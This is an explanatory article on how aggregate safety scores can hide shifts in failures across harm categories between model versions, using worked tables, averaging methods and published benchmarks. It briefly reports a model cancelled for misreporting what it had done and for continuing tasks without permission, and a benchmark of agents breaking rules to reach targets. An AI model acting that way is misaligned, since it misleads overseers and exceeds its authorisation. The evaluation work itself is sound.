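# Can one safety score summarise how a model's failures are distributed across categories from version to version?

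## Safety scores, failure categories and model versions

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful output. Testers send the model a large set of prompts, many written to draw out something dangerous, illegal or cruel, and count the bad answers. A full test yields thousands of judgements, too many for most people to use, so developers and evaluators usually reduce them to an **aggregate score**. This is one number computed from all the results, most often an average or a total. When a new model replaces an old one, they compare the two models' scores.

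Two models can have the same number of failures, and so the same aggregate score, but fail at different things. The older one may describe gore too freely but handle talk of self-harm well, while the newer one does the reverse. That difference might matter a lot to a school or hospital choosing between them.

### From one prompt to a score

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a convenient example because its makers have published most of the steps. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 **failure categories**, meaning named kinds of unsafe output or action, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate, and suicide and self-harm. MLCommons now lists over 24,000 test prompts per language. Half are public, for practice, and half are private, for the official test.

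Ghosh and colleagues give "How do I make a bomb?" as an example of a prompt. Suppose its writer has filed it under violent crimes. The model under test answers, and the answer goes to a **grader**, the person or program that labels an output as a failure and gives its category. Graders are now usually language models themselves. AILuminate uses several, tuned for the job and combined by a rule that MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can train a model to beat it, and people check a small percentage of the labels. *HELM Safety*, a collection of five safety benchmarks by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, includes a nearly identical prompt, for which the grader has to tell a safe answer that declines the request from an unsafe one that starts giving instructions.

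AILuminate's grader labels each answer as violating or nonviolating, so a vague outline of how to make a bomb and a working recipe count the same if both are violations. Some tests record more detail in grading but drop it in scoring. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) describes separate grading instructions for each of its 314 risk categories, with three possible marks for an answer. Its main metric is the share of answers that get the top mark, which is for refusals, so it doesn't distinguish between the two lower marks.

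A model's **category rate** is the percentage of prompts in a category on which it fails. If it fails on 12 of the 1,000 prompts in the violent-crimes category, its rate there is 1.2%. Each version of a model has twelve category rates, one for each category. AILuminate calculates the aggregate score by dividing the total number of violations across all categories by the total number of answers.

MLCommons then grades the model by dividing its score by that of a reference system built from small, openly available models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and higher ratios earn "Fair" or "Poor". "Excellent" requires violations in no more than 0.1% of answers, regardless of the reference system's score. The bands are wide enough that a new version could go from 1.4 times the reference score to 0.6 times, cutting its violations by more than half,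 and still be graded "Good".

Two weak points in this chain affect the categories in particular. AILuminate assigns each failure to the prompt's category, whatever kind of harm the answer contains. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt whose answer contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime; the failure still counts under defamation. The rates therefore strictly describe which kinds of prompt a model fails on. Graders also make mistakes, which may not be spread evenly across categories. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the grader's instructions changed the measured rates far more in some categories than in others.

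### Rates and profiles

Category rates measure how often a version fails in each category. A version's **failure profile** is the share of its failures that falls in each category, so the shares add to one. For example, an invented test might have 200 prompts in each of three categories.

| | Category rates (gore, self-harm, hate) | Failure profile (gore, self-harm, hate) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 80 failures | 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
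| New version, 40 failures | 10%, 5%, 5% | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |

The new version fails half as often in every category, but its profile, the share of failures in each category, is unchanged, so comparing only the profiles would miss the improvement.

Profiles can also make a category look worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose the developer fixes only the gore problem, and gore failures fall from 40 to 10. Self-harm failures stay at 20, but total failures drop to 50, so the share of self-harm rises from 0.25 to 0.40 even though no user is worse off. A profile also depends on the mix of test prompts, since doubling the number of self-harm prompts would roughly double the self-harm failures with no change in the model. Comparing two profiles makes sense only when both versions were tested on the same prompts, and even then the failure rates should be reported alongside them.

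### Two ways to average

There are two common ways to combine category failure rates into one number. If a category has n prompts and the model fails on f of them, the category's failure rate is f/n.

- The **average over prompts** is the sum of all the f divided by the sum of all the n. Every prompt counts equally, so a category counts in proportion to its size.
- The **average over categories** is the sum of all the rates f/n divided by the number of categories. Every category counts equally, so a prompt in a small category counts for more than a prompt in a large one.

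Statisticians call the first a micro average and the second a macro average. The two are equal if all categories have the same number of prompts. Otherwise they generally differ, and the gap depends on whether the model does worse in the small categories or the large ones.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a program that sorts 100 items into three classes of 50, 30 and 20. It gets 80 items right, so the average over items is 80.0%. But it gets only half of the smallest class right, and the average over classes is 74.4%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on real data, for a program that classifies types of forest cover. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms, the pooled score was 0.8916 and the average over classes was 0.8425, because the program did worse on the rare types. On a dataset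 of dried beans, the average over classes was slightly higher than the pooled score.

When two versions of a model are compared, the average failure rate over prompts and the average over categories can move in opposite directions, so two honest evaluators with the same data could report opposite results. In a hypothetical test with 900 prompts on hate and 100 on self-harm, the old version fails on 10% of each, while the new one fails on 7% of the hate prompts and 20% of the self-harm prompts. The failure rate falls from 10% to 8.3% when averaged over prompts, but rises from 10% to 13.5% when averaged over categories.

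Published tests use both conventions. AILuminate pools its prompts. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early Chinese benchmark whose overall score is the plain mean of 14 category rates. Eight of the categories cover ordinary safety topics, and six cover attacks that try to override the model's instructions. Kaiyom and colleagues average over whole benchmarks, which range from 100 prompts to 58,492 questions, so one prompt in the smallest has about 585 times the weight of one question in the largest. A few evaluators compute both kinds of score. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on software that flags unsafe behaviour by AI agents, weights six benchmarks equally in its headline score, although the largest has nine times as many examples as the smallest, and reports a separate pooled score as a check.

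Neither average is the correct one. The first weights each category by how many prompts someone happened to write for it, while the second depends on how the categories are divided, and those divisions change. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), one of the documents in which developers now publish results by category, OpenAI merged its "harassment" and "hate" categories because they overlapped. In an average of the category scores, this merger would count abusive speech once instead of twice, even if the model had not changed.

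### Who compares versions, and why

A **version** is one release or update of a model, compared with the release before it. One product name can cover several versions. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI lists two versions of GPT-5 Instant, one from August and one from October. In the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI (2026) reports results for the version shipped on 26 February 2026 and warns that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those in earlier cards. A reader who compares a number from last year's card with one from this year's may therefore be comparing the wrong versions.

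Developers compare versions to decide whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had regressed against its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. It had improved on "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and staying within scope. Jain explained the results area by area, with no overall figure. Developers also make such decisions more than once for a single model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review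 before a model can pass from research to use by employees, and from there to the public.

Businesses that build on a rented commercial model have less choice. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that vendors retire models on published schedules, after which customers must migrate or lose access. Customers can still decide which successor to take and what to test or guard against after the switch. Xu and Wu say that customers typically go by aggregate benchmark scores. They object that a net gain of two percentage points may consist of 100 test items on which the new model is more reliable and 80 on which it is less reliable. They study knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rather than safety, but a customer whose product depends on some of those 80 items has the same problem when the items test safety.

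*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents in situations where breaking a rule helps to reach a target, and compared nine models with their successors. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five successors and rose in four. Four of the nine changes were within sampling noise, so the firm finding is only that the Grok and GPT successors got worse, which shows that a new version can be less safe than the one it replaces.

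Regulators have begun to attach legal consequences to comparisons of safety between models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a privately run wiki, a developer can also avoid having to use independent evaluators by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which includes showing comparable performance on benchmarks. Whether a developer qualifies can therefore depend on whether "comparable" means equal total scores or a match in each category.

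### What is certain and what is in dispute

All of these people need to know whether a reader can tell what changed between two versions from the aggregate scores alone, and whether what the reader cannot see matters for the decision at hand.

A safety score that averages twelve category failure rates cannot show how the failures are distributed, because infinitely many sets of rates have the same average. The only exceptions are when a model fails on every prompt or on none. A better grader or a larger set of prompts would not change this.

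People disagree about how much it matters that a single score hides differences between kinds of failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and consider this a serious problem. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity. They criticise HarmBench, a well-known test of resistance to harmful requests, for reporting a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm, which in their view obscures differences in risk.

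Ghosh and colleagues defend the single grade because they designed it for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release, buy or permit a system. They also publish a grade for each category, because different uses carry different hazards, and MLCommons tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone. Xu and Wu accept that aggregate scores remain useful summaries of overall capability. Hardly anyone in this literature argues that a single score is enough, and the disagreement is over how often the detail it leaves out would change a decision.

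Whether one safety score is enough depends partly on the reader. A firm that uses a model to write database code can probably ignore a shift from gore failures to self-harm failures, but that shift matters to a counselling service for teenagers. The answer depends just as much on how failure rates change between versions in practice. If the rates in all categories rise and fall together, a reader can infer most of the detail from the total. If they often change differently, by more than chance would produce, the same total can hide a shift that the counselling service would have refused.

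## What a total loses and when it loses nothing that matters

In a hypothetical example, versions A and B of a model each answer the same 1,000 test prompts, 200 in each of five categories, and each fails 50 times.

| | Sexual content | Hate | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, A | 20 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| Failures, B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Rate, A | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
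| Rate, B | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Change in points, A to B | −7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | +5.5 | +4.5 | 0 |

Both versions score 5% by either kind of average, but B gives almost four times as many harmful answers about self-harm as A, and ten times as many about weapons.

Fifty failures can fall into five categories in 316,251 ways. Each way corresponds to a row of 50 failures and four dividers separating the categories, so the count is the number of ways to choose four of the 54 positions for the dividers. With 200 prompts per category, there are about 328 billion possible sets of results, and a total of 50 still rules out all but about one in a million of them. The remaining sets include those of A, B and a version that fails 50 times on weapons and never on anything else.

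### The score as a weighted sum

Both kinds of average are weighted sums of the category rates. For five categories the score is

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

where each r is a category's failure rate and each w is its weight: its share of the prompts in an average over prompts, or one fifth in an average over categories. The weights are never negative, and they add up to one.

The change in S between versions is the weighted sum of the changes in the category rates. If the weighted changes add up to zero, S stays the same. As long as every rate stays between 0% and 100%, four categories can change by any amount and some change in the fifth will cancel them. The weights determine which combinations cancel, but some combination always does if at least two categories have nonzero weight.

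Developers use sums like this to guide their work as well as to report it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorts benchmarks into categories such as instruction-following and safety, averages the normalised scores within each category, and then averages across the categories. The developers used the result to compare variants of the model and as a target for improvement. With equal weights, a variant that loses a point on safety and gains a point on instruction-following gets the same overall score as the variant it came from.

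### Gains and losses

Let G be the weighted sum of the improvements between two versions and L the weighted sum of the deteriorations. From A to B, with each category weighted at one fifth, G is (7.5 + 2.5)/5, or 2 points, and L is (5.5 + 4.5)/5, also 2 points. The failure score falls by G − L, which is zero here, so the score reflects none of the 4 points of total movement (G + L). Gains and losses that cancel in this way are called **offsetting changes**.

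Geographers have the same problem with maps. A county can have the same amount of forest as ten years ago even though loggers have cleared one valley and trees have grown back in another. *Detecting important categorical land changes while accounting for persistence* therefore divides the total change in a type of land into net change and "swap", the part in which gains and losses match. By this measure, all 4 points of change between A and B are swap.

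The old and new scores limit how much the categories can have changed. No category can improve by more than its old rate or worsen by more than its new one, so G + L cannot exceed the sum of the two scores, which is 10 points for A and B. Lower scores therefore leave less room for changes that the total doesn't show. If AILuminate's twelve categories were equally large, a model with the benchmark's top grade, which allows at most 0.1% violations overall, could fail on at most 1.2% of the prompts in any one category, even if all its failures fell there. A model that fails on 5% of prompts overall could fail on 60% of the prompts in one category.

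A category's failure rate is also a total, so changes within the category can cancel out. Versions A and B both fail on ten fraud prompts, but A's ten could be different from B's. Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied this in image-recognition programs in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They counted "negative flips", images that the old version labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flips", the reverse. The change in accuracy is the positive flips minus the negative ones. Two networks with the same design and training data and different random starting values both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of the images and fix errors on as many. Even an update to a much stronger design caused new errors on 3%.

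A score can change little even when many individual results change. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, found that updates with smaller performance gains tended to produce more negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Xu and Wu found both reliable gains and reliable losses in each of their nine upgrade comparisons.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how much models with similar overall scores differ within categories, though it covered general ability rather than safety and compared different models rather than successive versions of one. The study tested 15 open models on a large collection of questions and selected pairs whose overall accuracy in English differed by at most 5 percentage points. The median overall gap in those pairs was 1.24 points. The average gap within a subject category, ignoring which model did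 better, had a median of 4.70 points across pairs and was 8.46 for the most divergent pair. Some of that is noise, since gaps measured this way come out above zero even for two runs of the same model.

### When nobody has agreed on the weights

A and B tie under equal weights, but someone who cares more about self-harm than about sexual content would not accept the tie. The rates in the table limit how much difference the choice of weights can make. Because the weights add up to one, the change in S from A to B is a weighted average of the five category changes. It must therefore lie between −7.5 percentage points, with all the weight on sexual content, and +5.5, with all the weight on self-harm. Other weights can give any value in between. A reader who had seen only the two totals would have to allow for anything from −25 to +25, because all 50 failures might have been in one category before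 the update and in another after it.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one option scores at least as well as another under every set of non-negative weights only if it does at least as well in every dimension. An option that is at least as good everywhere can't fall behind under any such weights, but one that is worse in some dimension falls behind when that dimension gets all the weight. B is worse than A on self-harm and weapons and better on sexual content and hate, so neither version wins under all weights.

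People often agree roughly on the weights, so it is useful to know how much disagreement would change the verdict. Foster and colleagues measure this by blending the agreed weights with arbitrary ones and finding the largest share the arbitrary weights can have before the verdict could flip. Suppose B had failed only 5 times on fraud. Its score would then be 4.5%, half a point better than A's. The weighting least favourable to B puts everything on self-harm, where B is 5.5 points worse, so the largest safe share is 0.5/(0.5 + 5.5), or one twelfth. At that share, the weight of self-harm rises from 20% to about 27%, the other weights shrink in proportion, and B's lead disappears.

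Foster and colleagues tried the method on the Human Development Index, which ranks countries. The version they used gave equal weight to health, education and standard of living. A significant proportion of the comparisons between countries held under any weights, but many of those among the top ten were sensitive to the choice of weights.

### When one number is enough

The score loses nothing if all the rates rise and fall in proportion. If every category's rate in the new version is c times its old rate, the new score is also c times the old score, whatever the weights. Dividing the new score by the old one therefore gives c, and multiplying the old rates by c gives the new ones. If A's total fell from 50 failures to 25 in this way, a reader who had A's table could work out that sexual content had gone from 10% to 5% and self-harm from 2% to 1%. The score also loses nothing if every rate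 rises along a known curve as some common quantity rises, because the score then rises with that quantity too, and each value of the score corresponds to one set of rates. Whether the rates do move together cannot be determined from the score and has to be checked on category data.

A weaker condition is that no two categories move in opposite directions. If at least one failure rate falls and none rises, the score falls under any weights that count an improved category and stays the same under any others. The reader then knows the direction of the change without deciding how a failure on hate compares with one on weapons. Foster and colleagues point out that such a verdict holds even when the dimensions have no common scale. The size of the change in each category remains unknown. Ten fewer failures in total might mean two fewer in each category or ten fewer in sexual content alone, and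 the second update would be worth nothing to a firm that cares only about weapons.

Whether every category moves in the same direction also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the results. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found this when they trained three small language models to show less gender bias. They tested the models before and after on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes concerning age, religion, disability and other traits. Afterwards, accuracy was higher for every trait in all three models. However, half of BBQ's questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is a neutral one such as "not answerable". On those questions, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Overall accuracy for that trait still rose because the gains on the questions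 that do supply the information were larger. Some of Mistral 7B's gain came from following the answer format better, since before the training it often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed.

A score can also be enough when the rates move in different directions, if the decision depends only on expected harm. A category's expected harm is the number of requests users will make in it, times the chance of failure, times the harm per failure, and the total is the sum over all categories. If the weights in S are proportional to requests times harm per failure, S is proportional to total expected harm. Two versions with equal scores then have equal expected harm, and a buyer who wants only to minimise harm has no reason to prefer either. If equal weights were agreed, this would be true of A and B despite the differences in the table.

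Scoring safety with a weighted sum has a precedent in expected utility, the usual measure in economics for choices under risk. But it relies on strong assumptions. The people affected must agree on the weights. Harm must add up, so that the tenth failure on weapons does as much damage as the first and failures in one category do not make those in another worse. Failure rates on test prompts must also be proportional to those in real use.

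When a release rule sets a limit for each category, the decision no longer depends only on expected harm. Suppose a company will release a version only if it fails on no more than 8% of prompts in every category. A does not qualify, because it fails on 10% of the prompts on sexual content. B qualifies, because its worst rate is 7.5%. The two have the same score, so no cut-off on the score can reproduce the company's rule. Changing the weights does not help. If two or more categories carry weight, a version can go slightly over the limit in one and make up for it in another, which the limits are meant to prevent. If only one category carries weight, the score leaves out the others, which also have limits.

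The total is still enough to decide some cases. With five equal categories, a version that scores 1.6% or less must pass, because even if all of its failures (at most 16) fell in one category, the rate there would be no more than 8%. A version that scores above 8% must exceed the limit in at least one category. Between 1.6% and 8%, where A and B both lie, the company has to look at the category rates or at a score based on the worst category instead of an average.

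Some companies may prefer a rule that no category gets worse, which makes the old version's rates the limits. Under that rule, neither A nor B may replace the other. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two areas and better in a third, and Saachi Jain's reasons for cancelling it resemble this kind of rule more than a comparison of totals, although Jain also spoke of a trade-off.

### When the prompts change

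A and B answered the same prompts, but developers also revise their tests between versions, and this can change the total for reasons unrelated to the model. In another hypothetical case, an evaluator replaces a test of 800 prompts on hate and 200 on self-harm with one that has 500 of each. The evaluator runs the old model version on both tests and the new version only on the new test.

| | Hate | Self-harm | All |
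|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old test | 32 of 800 (4%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 5.6% |
| Old version, new test | 20 of 500 (4%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 8.0% |
| New version, new test | 15 of 500 (3%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 6.5% |

The old version's category rates are the same on both tests, but its overall failure rate rises from 5.6% to 8.0% because the new test has a larger share of the kind of prompts the old version handles badly. This gives their failure rate more weight in the sum.

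Changing the mix of categories has a sizeable effect on real benchmark scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew sets of 1,000 questions from one large pool in four ways, two of them copying the subject mix of well-known tests. An average model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points across the four in English and by 4.95 in Korean. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) rebalanced 19 benchmarks by pruning topics with too many questions. Overall scores moved substantially on benchmarks where models did much better on some topics than on others, and stayed comparatively stable where performance was even. This is expected, because a model that fails equally often in every category gets the same total whatever the mix.

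In the table, the new version fails less often than the old one in both categories, yet its overall failure rate is higher, at 6.5% against 5.6%. Someone who saw only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the new version is less safe. Statisticians call such a reversal **Simpson's paradox**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early data on Covid-19. A larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's patients were older on the whole, and age affected the risk of death more than country did.

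The encyclopedia also sets out when the reversal cannot happen. If both versions face the same mix of prompts, the category weights are identical, and a version that does better in every category must do better in total. This rules out a reversal between A and B. It also rules one out for the models of Paraschou and colleagues, who used the same questions before and after training but compare their finding to Simpson's paradox. A reversal is also impossible if the new version's highest failure rate in any category is lower than the old version's lowest. In the table above, the new version's 10% on self-harm is higher than the old version's 4% on hate, so a different mix of prompts for each version could reverse the result.

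The encyclopedia cites simulations suggesting that full reversals are rare, occurring in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But test designers do not change their prompts at random. If they keep adding prompts in the areas where models are weakest, each addition makes the total worse, counteracting the models' progress.

Demographers often compare death rates between populations of different ages. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, describes their usual correction, which is to choose one mix as the standard and recompute every total on it. On the old test's mix, the new version would score 4.4% against the old version's 5.6%. On the new mix, it scores 6.5% against 8.0%. The new version does better on any mix because both categories improved, though the size of the improvement depends on the mix.

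A second method divides the difference between two totals into parts, an approach Das Gupta traces to a 1955 paper by Kitagawa. In one common version, the part due to the mix is, for each category, the change in its share of prompts times the average of its two rates. The part due to the model is the change in its rate times the average of its two shares. Summed over both categories, the mix contributes +2.25 points and the model −1.35, for the observed rise of 0.9.

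*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark papers, applies a split of this kind to the share of papers that use a language model to score answers. That share rose by 7.96 points from 2024 to 2025. Changes within groups of similar papers accounted for 7.91 points and a change in the mix of papers for only 0.05, so the rise in the total was a fair guide to what had happened.

Neither method works if the prompts within a category have changed, because the category rates are then no longer comparable. OpenAI reports content-safety results for GPT-5.1 on a newer, harder set of prompts, built to represent difficult conversations from real use. A rate from the older set cannot serve as the baseline, even for a category that kept its name. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which corrects a test for AI agents that do office work, shows how much such changes can affect a score. GPT-4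 scored 49% on the original test and 57% on the corrected one, although the corrections changed the wording or the right answer in only 8% of the tasks, or about 14% counting those where the marking changed. The paper now relies only on comparisons between models that have taken the corrected test, so in practice the old model has to be run again.

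## Weighted, worst-category and composite scores

A company deciding whether to replace version A with version B has to reach a single decision, as does a hospital choosing which model to buy. A list of failure rates by category isn't enough, because someone still has to decide how much a failure on fraud matters relative to one on self-harm. A score expresses this judgement as a formula that other people can check, instead of leaving it to a meeting that may produce no record.

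A company that can rank any set of versions from best to worst without contradicting itself already has a score, in a sense, because the ranks are numbers and some formula would reproduce them. The formula need not be an average or be written down.

Fixing the formula in advance also stops people from choosing their evidence afterwards. Suppose a new version is no safer than the old one, and its twelve category rates differ from the old ones only by chance. The probability that at least one rate has fallen is over 99.9%, so a developer who can pick the category after seeing the results will nearly always have an improvement to report. A total is also less noisy than the category rates. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 1.5 points for a category of 200.

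Developers also need a single score during training, when they make many variants of a model and must pick one to build on. If either of two variants is equally likely to be better in each category, independently of the other categories, one variant will be better in all five categories only one time in 16, and in all twelve only one time in 2,048. Developers who refused to trade categories against each other could therefore hardly ever choose.

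Reflection, the company that makes the Beam model, averages over categories for this purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the team first rescales each benchmark score s:

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here f is the score of a model that Beam should at least match, and h is the score of a stronger model used as the target. This step gives the tests different weights even though they are averaged equally. If the two reference models score 80 and 90 on a safety test but 40 and 80 on an instruction-following test, a point gained on safety adds four times as much to z as a point gained on instruction-following. Reflection replaced the target model with stronger ones as development went on, which changed these weights, so totals are comparable only when they use the same reference models.

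To check whether a difference between two models is due to chance, the team uses a **paired bootstrap**. It redraws the test tasks at random 10,000 times, keeps both models' results on each task together, and recomputes the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the team treats the change as real. This accounts for an unlucky choice of tasks, but not for variation between training runs or systematic errors by the grader. The team also computes intervals for its categories, but "safety" is a single category. If the team applied the method only to the totals of A and B, it would find no difference.

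### Seven ways to score A and B

The arguments for one number do not require a plain average. Here are seven rules applied to the two versions.

| Rule | A | B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 5% | 5% | Tie |
| Failures weighted by severity | 95 | 310 | A |
| Highest rate in any category | 10% | 7.5% | B |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 3.3% | 4.7% | A |
| Geometric mean of pass rates | 94.94% | 94.99% | B |
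| No category above 8% | Fails | Passes | B |
| Tighter limits on self-harm and weapons | Passes | Fails | A |

All seven rules are reasonable. A company that fixes one in advance can't adjust it to suit the result, but its choice still largely determines which version ranks first.

### Severity weights

A **severity weight** is a number that sets how much a failure in one category counts relative to a failure in another. The table uses 1 for sexual content and hate, 2 for fraud, 5 for self-harm and 20 for weapons. A's score is 20 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 95, and B's is 5 + 10 + 20 + 75 + 200 = 310.

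This verdict doesn't depend on the exact weights. B has 20 fewer failures than A on sexual content and hate combined, and 20 more on self-harm and weapons combined. A therefore scores better whenever every failure on self-harm or weapons is weighted more heavily than any failure on sexual content or hate. Many people would accept that ordering without agreeing on specific weights.

A severity-weighted score is still a weighted sum, so a rise in one category can cancel a fall in another. A version with no failures on weapons and 40 on sexual content, but otherwise like version A, also scores 95. Heavy weights also magnify chance variation in categories where failures are rare. Version A failed on weapons once in 200 prompts, and that one answer makes up a fifth of its score. A second such failure would raise the score from 95 to 115.

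### Who justifies the weights

Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity give a principled reason for the grades, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The others rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative. Many of the scales run from 1 to 5 or from A to F. A weighted sum requires knowing how many times worse one harm is than another, but these scales only rank harms, so a 4 could be twice as bad as a 2 or a hundred times as bad.

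Clinicians can supply ratios for some harms. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels of urgency from a clinical assessment tool and had experts convert them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most urgent level thus counts ten times as much as the lowest level with a weight above zero. Where harm ends in court, money can serve as the unit. The same reviewers estimated a platform's yearly liability for copyright violations by multiplying five factors:

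- a failure rate of 0.6%
- a 1% share of relevant hostile requests
- a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to litigation
- 3.6 million queries a year
- about $31,600 in damages per case

The product is roughly $14,000, reported to the order of magnitude as about $10,000. If damages were at the high end of their range, $2.9 million per case, the product would be about 90 times as large.

A weight for expected harm also has to reflect how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues object to calling a benchmark's failure rate a "probability", because the rate depends on which prompts someone wrote. They suggest multiplying it by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts on self-harm and 95.1% on hate. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000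 concerned hate. The estimated failures per 100,000 queries are therefore about 1 for self-harm and 7 for hate.

These frequencies can reverse the severity-weighted ranking of A and B. Two prevalences in the review's table appear to be swapped, so sexual content makes up either 5.93% or 0.79% of queries. Even the lower figure is more than 15 times that for self-harm, enough to outweigh a severity ratio of 5 to 1. Excluding weapons, B therefore causes less expected harm. With weapons included at a weight of 20, A is better only if weapons requests make up more than about one query in 200 (using the higher figure for sexual content) or one in 1,800 (using the lower).

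Setting the weights therefore requires several contributors. The service's operator has conversation logs that show what users ask. Clinicians, police and security specialists know more about the consequences of a bad answer. The people at risk also have a claim to be heard, because demographic groups can disagree systematically about how harmful the same scenario is, as Yu and colleagues note. A developer that publishes a severity-weighted score should be ready to say where each weight came from, and a buyer with different users should replace the developer's frequencies with its own.

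Even well-sourced weights can be unsuitable for some decisions. In the trial benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave below-standard replies in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts, but the estimated harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, mainly because the reviewers assumed a 59% platform share for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. A public health official might want the harm comparison, but a school choosing between the two models should ignore it.

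### The worst category

A **worst-category score** is the highest failure rate in any category. It needs no severity weights, and good results in some categories can't offset a bad result in another. B does better on this score because its highest rate, 7.5% on self-harm, is lower than A's 10% on sexual content.

The rule treats a percentage point on sexual content as equal to a point on weapons, which is a judgement about severity. It also ignores every category but the worst, so B's failure rate on weapons could rise from 5% to 7% without changing its score. The score tends to get worse as an evaluator adds categories. If a version's true failure rate is 5% in every category and each category has 200 prompts, the highest measured rate will average nearly 7% with five categories and about 7.5% with twelve.

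Real models can have nearly the same average score and nearly the same worst-category score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports how often 13 openly available models refused or redirected harmful requests in 15 categories. These figures are pass rates, so higher is safer.

| | Average of categories | Lowest category | Self-harm | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 90.1% |
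| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 71.4% |

Muse Glimmer and GPT-OSS-120B are separate models, not successive versions of one. But a counselling service that switched from Muse Glimmer to GPT-OSS-120B would see little change in either summary, even though the failure rate on self-harm prompts would rise from 11.7% to 27.7%.

"Worst-case" can also refer to the form of a test item on which a model scores lowest, rather than to its worst category. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard organised around the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The dashboard comes from a group called EuroSafeAI, not from the EU. The group rewrites each of 1,188 test items in several ways, for instance more casually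 or as part of a realistic work scenario. The dashboard's average view counts all the rewritten forms, while its worst-case view averages the model's lowest score on each item.

Scores for 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points under the worst-case rule. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B all averaged about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores were 50, 49 and 36. The rule therefore reveals fragile behaviour that is not visible in the average. Part of the drop is automatic, though, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five forms of an item has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Some rewritten items may also have tested something else, since a human checker judged that 83% of a sample kept the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

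Taking each item's minimum does not stop differences between categories from cancelling out, because the overall score is still the mean of the four risks. Emmerson and colleagues print a dashboard view in which xAI's models score 59.6 overall and Z.ai's score 59.3, both a C+. But xAI is 10 points ahead on cyber offence, while Z.ai is almost 7 ahead on manipulation and 5 ahead on loss of control.

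### Geometric means

A **geometric mean** is the nth root of the product of n numbers. One low number reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average, so designers use it when they want good results in one area to compensate less for bad results in another.

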